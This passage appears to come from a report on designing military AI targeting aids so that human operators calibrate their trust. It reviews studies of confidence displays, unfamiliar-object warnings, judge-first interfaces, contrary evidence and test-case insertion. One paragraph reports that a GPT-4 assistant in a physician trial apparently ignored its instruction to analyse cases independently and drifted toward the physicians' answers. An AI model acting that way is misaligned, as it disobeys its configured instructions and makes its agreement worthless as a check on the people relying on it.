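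Now suppose the camera passes over a combine harvester. The formula has no term for "neither", so if the harvester produces scores of 4 and 1, the display will report an 82% chance of a launcher. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, US Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere) calls this the closed-world assumption. Traditional models assign every image to a category learned in training, and can do so with high confidence even when the object belongs to none of them.

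A change in the base rate also makes the displayed confidence wrong, even when every object is familiar. If developers fit the confidence correctly on equal numbers of launchers and lorries, a box marked 95% will be right only 28% of the time in the earlier province, where one vehicle in fifty is a launcher. If they know the new base rate and the vehicles otherwise look the same, developers can correct for this by multiplying the original odds of 19 to 1 by 2/98. They have no similar formula for a decoy that nobody included in the test.

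A language model's stated confidence, such as "I am 90% sure", is generated text like the rest of its answer, and training may not have tied it to how often the model is right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), a set of very hard academic questions, also asked models for their confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 3% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of around 90 percentage points. This figure exaggerates the model's overconfidence in ordinary use, because the compilers kept questions that leading models got wrong, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But its stated confidence was worthless on unusually hard questions, which are the ones where an intelligence officer is most likely to want it.

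*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes hallucination partly to how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. The paper proposes deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. An army buying a language model could score its trials this way, but a model that abstains sensibly on test questions could still be overconfident about a ship's manifest.

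### Does good confidence information help people decide?

McGuirl and Sarter ran the experiment that did most to establish the idea. They had two groups of 15 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that advised them on ice forming on the aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, including how it had changed over time.

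The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. So the display seems to have improved both their beliefs and their actions. But these pilots could feel the aircraft respond and had time to change their minds. An officer who has just approved a strike may not have that feedback or time.

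Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory (Marusich, Files and colleagues, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*) point out that confidence displays work only if accurate confidence measures exist and people can use them effectively. They think the second condition is difficult to meet when a system's reliability changes quickly. A person's trust at one moment strongly predicts their trust at the next, and they adjust it less and less over time, at least when the system's reliability is constant. Trust can therefore lag well behind a change in the system. For example, displayed confidence can drop from 95% to 60% as soon as fog arrives, but an analyst who has used the system for a month may take much longer to adjust their trust.

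Users also need to compare the AI's confidence with their own accuracy, which most of them have probably never seen measured under the conditions they face. Ventura and colleagues mention recent work in which researchers argue for considering both the AI's and the user's probability of being correct, since the AI's confidence alone can't show which is more likely to be right.

Designers also have to choose how to display the uncertainty. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control*, for example, describes two designs for a military map on which software has identified possible targets. One prints the uncertainty about a target's identity in a label, and the other uses a dot with details that appear when the user hovers over it. Labels clutter a busy map. Hovering avoids this, but it seems a poor way to warn users who have no doubts, since they have no reason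 to move the cursor there.

### Warnings that conditions lie outside those tested

Because a model can be very confident about an unfamiliar object, some systems calculate familiarity separately. The skin-cancer software in Ventura and colleagues' study gave a melanoma score and a reliability score. It calculated the reliability score by comparing how the network processed an image with how it had processed similar training images. In one case the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was 11, a warning that a user who saw only the melanoma score would have missed.

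Harris and colleagues tested how people respond to such warnings, using 130 online participants and a model that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to check 15 classifications and correct the mistakes. A green border meant the model's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Each round contained five mistakes, all with yellow borders. For half of the participants, the mistakes were cats and dogs that the model had confused, while for the other half they were animals the model had never learned to classify, such as squirrels.

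| | Unfamiliar animals | Confused cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected, out of five | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Average time to correct a mistake | 9.1 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| Rated understanding of how the model works, out of five | 3.18 | 2.85 |

Participants who saw the unfamiliar animals felt they understood the model better and worked faster, but they left 15% of the mistakes uncorrected, compared with 9% in the other group. Harris and colleagues suggest that warnings that made obvious sense may have led people to relax, though they add that the difference is small and could be spurious. The two groups also saw different pictures.

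Both groups had flags that caught every mistake, which is far better than any unit should expect. Many participants still checked the green images, and some said that having to check everything defeated the purpose of the algorithm. Those checks were wasted effort because the flags were perfect, but with a real flag they may be the only way to find a mistake that the software marked as safe. The experiment didn't measure how often people would find such mistakes.

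A developer can also describe a system's limits before anyone uses it. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 people in the UK, who each rated 15 of the skin-cancer system's predictions. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, while three others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot.

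Only the demonstration of limitations reliably affected calibration, and its effect was modest. Compared with seeing no examples, it changed people's ratings of individual predictions on some measures of the system's performance but not others. It had no reliable effect on overall trust once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds. It hardly mattered whether the examples were confident or unconfident.

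Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than what people learn in advance, but their comparison overstates the case. The particular set of 15 predictions a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust ratings were, compared with about 3% for the introduction. The researchers measured calibration mostly as the distance between a person's rating and the system's performance on that person's set. That distance would have varied from set to set even if everyone had rated every prediction 70% without looking. The ratings themselves are a fairer test. The set explained about 6% of the variation in ratings, and the introduction explained about 5%.

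The study also found no improvement in calibration over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, because the researchers didn't tell participants the correct diagnoses. Participants could look for signs of trouble on the display but couldn't check whether they had read them correctly.

### The age and source of the data

Confidence and familiarity both describe the model, and high confidence can be justified even when the image being analysed is seven years old. The Australian defence research organisation DST Group lists several kinds of uncertainty about information, including its currency (the time between an event and its appearance on the display), lineage (the route it took) and source credibility. The officers who nearly boarded the Chinese ship did not know the lineage of their report, and a line reading "drafted with a chatbot, manifest not checked" might have helped them more than any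 probability.

Marusich and colleagues suggest sorting problems with the information into categories such as incomplete, inconsistent and imprecise, and linking each problem to its source. A single score of 60% could mean a blurred image or two good reports that contradict each other. An analyst would ask for another drone pass if the image were blurred, but would telephone somebody about the contradictory reports.

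Knowing how old the data is may not be enough to use it safely. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes two experiments run for Canada's defence research agency. Volunteers played an infantry soldier and had to shoot only enemies. In the first experiment, 24 people worked without help, with a rifle-mounted aid that lit up for friends, or with a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. Both aids increased correct shots at enemies and reduced shots at friends.

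The second experiment used only the map, in four blocks with another 24 volunteers.

1. The dots moved in real time.
2. The dots lagged ten seconds behind, and nobody told the participants.
3. The dots lagged by ten seconds, and participants knew it.
4. The dots moved in real time again.

Participants shot more than 90% of the enemies in every block. They shot at friends far more often in both blocks with the lag than in either block without it, and telling them about the lag made no significant difference. Their response bias had shifted towards shooting. A likely reason is that a friend who walks for ten seconds at a normal pace ends up about 15 metres from his dot, so the map shows nobody where he is standing, which the user takes as evidence of an enemy.

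The warning always came after a block without one, so participants may have already noticed the lag, and the comparison can't cleanly isolate the effect of knowing about it. But if they had noticed, the result is more worrying, because they kept shooting at friends anyway. A user who knows that a dot is ten seconds old must still work out where the friend might be now, with a possible enemy in view. A better display could show where the friend might be, for example by replacing each dot with a circle that grows until the next update.

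How long data stays useful depends on what it shows. A walking soldier's position is out of date after ten seconds, while a photograph of a bridge may be good for years. Printing a date beside each image helps only analysts who know how fast that kind of object changes and have time to think about it. Software could compare the image's age with how fast the object changes, and flag the image when it is probably too old for the decision.

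### Why explanations can mislead

An explanation is supposed to let the user judge a recommendation on its merits. It might highlight the part of an image that most influenced the model, list the source data, or give reasons in text. Ventura and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that explanations can raise trust without reliably improving decisions, and can create misplaced confidence when people treat them as arguments for the answer rather than evidence for checking it.

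Wrong recommendations also come with explanations, which may be just as convincing as those for right ones. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and an analyst with no other information accepts 60% of them at random, or about 48 right ones and 12 wrong ones. If equally convincing explanations raise the acceptance rate to 80%, the analyst accepts about 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. This could be an improvement if the analyst had been too sceptical. But the analyst is no better at telling good advice from bad, and an instruction to accept more recommendations would have had the same effect.

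A useful explanation has to look different when the recommendation is wrong. For example, it could give the analyst a close-up of the supposed launch tube to check. Right recommendations might pass that check 90% of the time, and wrong ones 30% of the time.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Check succeeds | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Check fails | 8 | 14 | 36% |

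The explanation now separates recommendations worth following from those worth investigating. If the check had succeeded for 90% of both right and wrong recommendations, the share that were right would have stayed at 80% in every row, however persuasive the close-up looked. Before fielding a system, developers can test whether the check succeeds more often for right recommendations by running the kind of trial suggested earlier for the Israeli experiment, which includes recommendations known to be wrong.

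A language model's fluent justification does badly by this standard. A highlighted image does somewhat better. A highlight on the snow around a vehicle gives the analyst good reason to doubt the box, although a highlight on the vehicle doesn't prove that it is a launcher. Links to the original reports may be the most useful, but only if the analyst has time to open them.

How much the display leaves the user to decide also matters. Sarter et al. tested pilots in icing conditions with status displays, which report what is wrong with the aircraft, and command displays, which tell the pilot what to do about it. Both helped when they were accurate, but pilots with inaccurate displays did worse than with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. For targeting, this would favour a display that reads "possible launcher, image 40 minutes old" over one that reads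 "strike", at least when the officer has time to decide what to do.

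## How can a system be designed to make its users question it?

Even an accurate warning does not help an analyst who doesn't read it before approving a recommendation. Questioning prompts, which researchers often call cognitive forcing functions, are features that make users examine a recommendation before they accept it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to pause, complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Most of the experiments on AI advice used online volunteers or doctors, so military designers have to judge how much of the evidence applies to military users.

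### One lorry, two interfaces

Suppose a drone photographs a lorry carrying irrigation pipes, parked under trees beside a farm. The detector mistakes the pipes for launch tubes and classifies the lorry as a missile launcher, with a stated confidence of 88%. An analyst has to decide whether to pass the detection to the targeting officer.

| Step | Interface that asks for approval | Interface that asks for a judgement first |
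|---|---|---|
| 1 | The image appears with a box labelled "launcher, 88%" | The image appears with a plain marker on the vehicle |
| 2 | The analyst looks at the box | The analyst chooses "launcher", "other vehicle" or "cannot tell" |
| 3 | The analyst clicks "approve" or "reject" | The software stores that answer, then shows its own |
| 4 | Approved boxes go to the targeting officer | If the answers differ, the analyst needs another image or a colleague's view before deciding |
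| 5 | The log records "approved" | The log records both answers and the final decision |

In the approval interface, the analyst reads "launcher" before studying the vehicle, and the pipes look enough like launch tubes to confirm the label. In the other interface, the analyst has to identify the vehicle and may notice that the pipes are too thin, but could also make the same mistake as the software.

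Asking for a judgement first is useful mainly because it reveals disagreements. In the earlier example of 100 cluttered images, the aid and the operator would agree on 62 and be right on 56 of those (90%). The aid would be right on only 14 of the other 38. The unit would therefore know which 38 images most need another drone pass. An approval interface can't produce that list because analysts never give an answer of their own.

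The marker also gives advice, since an analyst who knows that the software marks only suspected launchers will expect to see one. Designers can weaken this hint by also marking some vehicles that the software classifies as harmless. Hiding the advice is harder when analysts use the software to search. They could search the whole area before seeing any boxes, which would guard against omission errors, but they would lose most of the time the detector was supposed to save. Judging first is therefore best suited to preventing commission errors about an object already in view.

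The system also needs to offer users the option to answer "cannot tell" before it shows its advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. An analyst who would have answered "cannot tell" may adopt the software's label instead, and nobody will learn that the image was too poor to use.

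### Does judging first reduce over-reliance?

The experiment that introduced forcing functions to research on AI advice was about food. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals. The workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others used one of three forcing designs:

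- They made their own decision, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
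| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Designs that force users to question the AI's advice reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. Even with such a design, people given wrong advice did much worse than people who had no AI.

Forcing also hardly changed overall accuracy, which suggests that it made people reject some good advice. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and accuracy on the correct ones appears to have fallen from about 72% to 67%, by a rough calculation from rounded averages. A trial that reports only over-reliance can therefore make a prompt look better than it is.

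The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that judging first works better than waiting. People found the forcing designs more complex, and the more someone trusted or liked a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't, but only when the score covered the whole answer, including the replacement. Both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to replace.

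Later tests are less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group answered alone, then pasted their answers and the case into the AI and received a summary of where their answers matched the AI's and where they differed. The group that used the AI first scored 85% and the group that judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that judged first scored 8.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

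The trial was a poor test of protection against bad advice because the AI scored close to 90% on its own. When advice is that good, physicians who stick to their first answer will usually do worse. Everett and colleagues also took their 75% figure for physicians without AI from the first answers of the group that judged before seeing the AI's advice, so some of that group's improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case.

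The trial also exposed a problem with using a chatbot as the second opinion. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. If the software adjusts its answer to match the analyst's, their agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right. A safer design records the software's answer before giving it the analyst's.

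Some experiments found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites one with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists, cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues that found forcing strategies ineffective against biases in diagnosis.

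Having users make their own judgment before seeing the aid's advice probably helps most when they can do the task fairly well alone and the aid sometimes makes serious mistakes. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* found that people who form their own view first make mistakes that are less alike, so this approach may also help groups more than individuals.

### Requiring evidence before acceptance

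An interface can show the recommendation immediately but make the analyst support it before approving it.

1. The software displays its recommendation and keeps the "approve" button disabled.
2. The analyst outlines the feature that identifies the object, or selects the report that supports the claim.
3. The software enables the button and stores the evidence with the decision.
4. The next reviewer sees the evidence as well as the approval.

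The aim is to prevent commission errors by people who haven't looked properly. It should also help reviewers who would otherwise rely on a colleague's approval, by showing them what that colleague relied on.

There is surprisingly little direct evidence that designing a system to make its users question it works. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) seems to credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to consider why it might be wrong, but none of the three forcing designs in that study's results asked people to do this. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, describes prompts that make users read the material first, highlight parts of it or formulate their own answer. It also cites the Buçinca study as evidence that forcing can make automation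 bias worse.

Analysts may look only for evidence that supports the recommendation. An analyst who has already accepted that a lorry carrying pipes is a launcher will outline the pipes and write "launch tubes". A better prompt would name the most likely alternative and ask for a feature that rules it out, such as a launching mechanism that a pipe lorry wouldn't have.

Asking people for feedback on a system's output can also lower their trust too far. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review the output of a simulated object detector. Some only said whether each classification was correct, while others adjusted the boxes around the objects. Those who adjusted boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. People in every group came to believe the detector was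 getting worse, although its accuracy never changed.

Honeycutt and colleagues did not find that adjusting the output had the same effect when people classified texts by topic and edited a list of relevant words. They suggest that choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, while a box is either in the right place or not. A military analyst's work is more like correcting boxes. Analysts who spend all day fixing the edges of boxes may wrongly conclude from those errors that the detector is bad at finding launchers.

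The evidence should also be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. An analyst who must read twenty reports to find support for one sentence will probably pick the first report that mentions the right town.

### Does the prompt add information or only a click?

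A useful prompt gives analysts new information about a recommendation or makes them produce some, such as an independent judgement. An "Are you sure?" box looks the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so it gives them no new reason to believe or doubt it, and they soon click "yes" out of habit.

Before the Minab strike, staff who believed the database would honestly have ticked a box reading "I confirm that this target is current", so the box would only have added a click. A prompt that showed the database entry beside a recent commercial image and asked "Do these show the same use of the building?" would have given them new information. They could still have answered wrongly, but they would have had a chance to see the football field.

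Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between a forcing design that simply made people wait 30 seconds and their other forcing designs. A pause adds no information by itself, but people in that experiment had a picture of the meal to study while they waited. An officer who has only a one-line summary can do much less with 30 seconds, unless the interface also lets the officer read the sources.

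### Showing the case against a recommendation

Software can also look for reasons to doubt its own recommendation. One version works like this:

1. The detector classifies the vehicle as a launcher.
2. The software searches other images and reports for the evidence that fits this classification worst.
3. A separately trained model classifies the same image without seeing the detector's answer.
4. The display shows the contrary evidence and any disagreement beside the recommendation, before the analyst can approve it.

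For the lorry, the strongest contrary evidence might be an image from the previous week that shows it delivering pipes to the farm. This technique targets commission errors that happen because the analyst never considered another explanation.

The best recent evidence comes from a trial with doctors, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial gave six cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 physicians who had AI training. The researchers had deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations. Some physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who received both the reminder and the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points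 higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging because the participants were professionals, the model was fairly recent and half of the advice was wrong. But everyone who saw the traffic light also received the reminder about accuracy, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the light. The deliberate errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to catch. Those models wouldn't necessarily make a mistake that researchers inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they might all get a naturally difficult case wrong.

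A second model could be nearly useless as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a detector makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and a second model disagrees with 8 of the 80 right ones. If it also disagrees with 14 of the wrong ones, only 6 of the 78 undisputed recommendations are wrong, or about 8%. If the two models were trained on the same images, the second might disagree with only 4 of the wrong ones. Then 16 of the 88 undisputed recommendations would be wrong, or about 18%, which is hardly better than the original 20%. Analysts would probably still trust those recommendations more because two models agreed.

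Contrary evidence might also make analysts more reluctant to accept any recommendation, without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes a way to separate these effects. In the study, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text. Some had no help, and some received an AI recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternative interpretations. Others explored the evidence without a recommendation. The researchers measured how well people distinguished texts that contained the theme from texts that didn't, and how readily they said the theme was present. A trial of contrary evidence in targeting needs both measures.

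### Withholding a recommendation

A system that is likely to be wrong can leave the decision to the user.

1. Testers measure the system's accuracy and the operators' unaided accuracy in each condition.
2. The software estimates its chance of being right about the current object.
3. If that chance is below the operator's own accuracy, it gives no recommendation and states why.
4. The operator decides alone or asks for more information.

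Withholding recommendations in the conditions where the system is weakest is meant to reduce commission errors there. This could be very valuable when users have poor resolution. If the earlier hypothetical aid gave no recommendations in clutter, an operator who always followed its recommendations would score 87.5% instead of 82.5%, even without knowing how its accuracy varied.

However, the threshold has to suit the operator. Someone who is right only 60% of the time in clutter should follow the aid there, because it is right 70% of the time. Withholding its advice would lower their overall accuracy from 82.5% to 77.5%. The software must also be able to detect clutter, and it may be badly overconfident about the objects that most need a human's attention.

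A missing recommendation can also cause omission errors. If the detector shows nothing both when it finds no launcher and when it can't tell whether one is there, the analyst will assume that uncertain areas are safe. Shading the areas the software couldn't assess would distinguish the two cases.

How people react when an AI withholds advice depends partly on how good they think they are at the task. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 online participants make eight personal-finance decisions. One group was told that the AI would advise when its input was judged to be beneficial, and the AI then withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions. The other group always received advice. The researchers compared how often people accepted the advice on the last two decisions, when both groups received it.

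The 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest accepted the later advice in 53% of responses when the AI had earlier withheld some of its advice, compared with 38% when it had always advised. The figures for everyone else were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that withholding advice spared the confident participants the effort of repeatedly weighing it against their own views.

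Another possible explanation is that the AI in the comparison group, which always gave advice, annoyed the most confident people. On two of the middle decisions, it recommended one good option even to those who had already chosen another good one. More importantly for calibration, the AI's advice was always sound and the withholding was random. The experiment therefore suggests that withholding advice won't necessarily put experienced users off a system, but it doesn't show that the technique protects anyone from bad advice.

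### Cues triggered by the user's behaviour

A system can also prompt users only when they seem to be relying on it too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020) developed this idea with a drone simulator in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. Participants flew along a road and inspected checkpoints for potholes, either by looking at the image themselves or by using the drone's automatic inspection.

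In good weather, the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and its accuracy fell to 50%. An indicator on the screen always showed its current reliability. The software then looked for over-reliance as follows:

1. It compared the expected accuracy of manual and automatic inspection in the current weather.
2. It recorded an instance of over-trust whenever the participant chose automatic inspection although manual inspection was more accurate.
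3. If this had also happened at one or both of the previous two checkpoints, it showed a cue.
4. It repeated the check at the next checkpoint.

Okamura and Yamada gave each of four groups a different cue: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no cue. They analysed data from the 116 participants who inspected at least 15 checkpoints.

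| During the storm | No cue | Written message |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections done manually | 22% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 72% |

People who received no cue kept using the automatic inspection despite the thunder, the darkness and the falling indicator. Compared with no cue, the written message made people inspect the road themselves much more often, but none of the other cues clearly did. The written message also improved people's ability to distinguish damaged from undamaged road, though the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant.

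Accuracy rose about as much as one would expect from the change in behaviour. Manual inspections were right about 86% of the time during the storm. Someone who did 22% of inspections manually and left the rest to the drone would expect to be right 58% of the time, and someone who did 63% manually would expect 73%. The gain may therefore have failed to reach statistical significance more because the groups were small than because the cue was useless. The results exclude 78 of the 194 people who joined, because they flew off course and didn't inspect enough checkpoints.

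The main limitation is that the software has to identify when the human is more accurate than the machine. In the simulator, the researchers controlled the machine's accuracy and could predict that manual inspection would be better in the storm. A military system with that information could withhold its recommendation. A behavioural cue is more useful when the software can detect only a possible problem, for example when an analyst has approved thirty boxes in clutter without enlarging an image. Fast approval alone is poor evidence of over-trust, because an analyst with an excellent aid in clear conditions has good reason to work quickly.

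de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, describe a drone-supervision experiment that measured this behaviour directly. Participants received target identifications from four aircraft and could look at the image before accepting each one. In one condition, three aircraft were always right and the fourth was right 70% of the time. Participants who knew which aircraft was faulty checked it more than the others. But they also checked the three perfect aircraft more than participants did when all four were perfect. A warning about one detector may therefore make analysts spend time checking others that work well.

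Showing cues selectively should at least save users effort. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that continually monitoring information about a machine can increase people's workload. It describes a later method, Pred-RC, that predicts how a cue would change a person's reliance and uses the prediction to decide whether to show the cue. How often prompts can appear before people start ignoring them is a separate problem.

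### Inserting known test cases

Designers can address the reliability paradox by inserting test cases, which give users more errors to find. Airport X-ray screening uses a technique called threat image projection for a similar problem. AHRQ, the American government's healthcare research agency, warns that clinicians who use AI can also lose vigilance.

1. The software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.
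2. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat.
3. The software tells the screener that the threat was artificial and records whether they found it.
4. Supervisors use the results to see who needs more training and on which kinds of threat.

A military version could use two kinds of test. Adding a launcher to an area that the detector left unmarked would test for omission errors, as the airport system does. Drawing a false box around a bus would test for commission errors. A unit that used only one kind of test wouldn't know how often its analysts made the other kind of error.

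Inserting cases with known errors can help evaluators estimate the share of the system's errors that users catch. They can't calculate this from ordinary records because nobody knows where all the errors were. A precise estimate requires many tests. If an analyst catches 6 of 10 false boxes, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. Catching 60 of 100 narrows that range to 50% to 70%.

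An experiment on radiologists shows how much such tests could reveal. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital that tested them only with correct advice would have missed most of the difference between the groups. The experiment didn't test whether regular exposure to false suggestions reduces this weakness.

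The tests are useful only to the extent that they resemble real errors. If artificial launchers have slightly sharp edges, analysts will learn to look for sharp edges. Tests based on last year's decoys may also give a unit false confidence about this year's.

Test cases also distort what users learn about the system. If an aid makes 100 recommendations with two mistakes and the unit adds five false ones, seven of the 105 that analysts see are wrong. Analysts who never find out which were tests will believe the aid is wrong more than three times as often as it is. Revealing each test right after the analyst responds solves this, provided analysts remember to leave the tests out of their estimate.

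A false target inserted as a test in a live military system could reach an artillery unit, whereas an airport can recheck a bag while the passenger waits. The software would have to remove each test before it left the analyst's screen, and that safeguard would need testing too. Analysts might also dismiss a strange but real target as another test. Inserting tests into recorded images during quiet periods may be safer for a unit in combat, but analysts who know the images are old may attend to them differently.

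### Evidence from military users

The trials of judging first, traffic lights, withholding and behavioural cues described above used online participants or physicians, and threat image projection comes from civilian airport security. The drone-supervision study is closer to military work, and several of its researchers were at the US Air Force Academy, but it tested how information about faulty aircraft affected people's checking and did not test a prompt triggered by their behaviour.

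In the West Point experiment, cadets answered before seeing the advice, but only so that researchers could count how often they changed their answers. No cadets saw the advice immediately, so the results can't show whether answering first protected them from relying on it too much.

Researchers could easily adapt the experiment to use an algorithm whose advice is sometimes worth following. They could show half of the cadets the advice along with the aircraft, and ask the rest to answer before seeing it. Comparing the groups would show whether judging first improves cadets' decisions or only makes them defend their first answer.

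Time may limit what armies can borrow from medicine. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case, while one Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. An analyst with 20 seconds can't write an assessment, read a summary of disagreements and reconsider. In that time, the system could at most collect a quick first answer or show one piece of contrary evidence.

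## When is it worth biasing a system toward questioning?

Questioning a recommendation takes time, but acting on a wrong one can kill people. This imbalance is the main argument for designing a system to encourage users to question its recommendations, even when they are probably right.

Users are also unlikely to become cautious enough on their own, because they seldom see the errors that would teach them caution. Developers know more about those errors from testing, so it makes sense for them to build some of that caution into the system. Frequent prompts might also lead users to watch the system more closely, somewhat as they would watch an unreliable one, without the extra errors.

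This is a good argument for some questioning, but not for any particular amount. A prompt that nobody reads takes up time without preventing errors, and a prompt can also lead people to reject good advice.

### A rule for when to prompt

Suppose a user is about to accept a recommendation, and the software can either let them or show a questioning prompt first. Whether the prompt is worthwhile depends on six quantities:

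- $p$ is the chance that the recommendation is wrong.
- $d$ is the chance that the prompt makes the user catch an error they would otherwise have missed.
- $L$ is the loss from acting on an uncaught error.
- $c$ is the cost of the delay.
- $f$ is the chance that the prompt makes the user reject correct advice they would otherwise have accepted.
- $M$ is the loss from rejecting correct advice.

The prompt prevents a loss of $L$ if the recommendation is wrong and the user catches the error, which happens with probability $p\,d$. It costs $c$ every time. If the recommendation is right, which has probability $1-p$, the prompt also causes a loss of $M$ with probability $f$. The software should therefore show the prompt when

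$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,M$$

Solving for $p$ gives the threshold above which a prompt is worthwhile:

$$p^* = \frac{c + fM}{dL + fM}$$

The numbers in the table are invented. Acting on a wrong recommendation counts as 100 times as bad as a short delay ($L = 100$), and rejecting a correct one counts as ten times as bad ($M = 10$). In every row, $f$ is 5%.

| Situation | $d$ | $c$ | Prompt when the chance of error exceeds |
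|---|---|---|---|
| Some time to spare | 60% | 1 | 2.5% |
| Missile defence, where delay is dangerous | 60% | 20 | 34% |
| Some time to spare, but users are tired of prompts | 10% | 1 | 14% |
| Missile defence, and users are tired of prompts | 10% | 20 | Never |

The earlier hypothetical aid was wrong 5% of the time in clear conditions and 30% in clutter. With a threshold of 2.5%, it should prompt users to question it in both conditions. With a threshold of 14%, it should prompt them only in clutter, and with 34% it should not prompt them at all. The same software could therefore warrant a strong bias toward questioning in one headquarters and none in another.

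In the last row, a prompt about a recommendation that is certainly wrong would prevent an average loss of only 10, which is less than the loss from the delay. Missile defence may also have a much larger $M$, because a crew that rejects a correct warning lets the missile through. Raising $M$ to 100 in the second row moves the threshold from 34% to 38%.

A high threshold doesn't make it acceptable to fire on a recommendation that is 30% likely to be wrong. The rule only compares a particular prompt with no prompt. If neither is good enough, the crew needs a faster or better way to check. A link to a headquarters that can see friendly aircraft would raise $d$ and lower $c$.

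The food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues implies more realistic values, roughly 25% for $d$ and 7% for $f$. With the other values as in the first row, these raise the threshold from 2.5% to 6.6%. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad and delay did no harm, the threshold would be about 22%. The AI in that experiment was wrong 25% of the time, only just above 22%, which fits the finding that forcing barely changed overall accuracy.

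The rule is only as good as the estimate of $p$. If the software is 99% confident that a combine harvester is a launcher, a prompt triggered only by low stated confidence won't appear. Designers should probably let a warning that conditions are unfamiliar trigger the prompt too.

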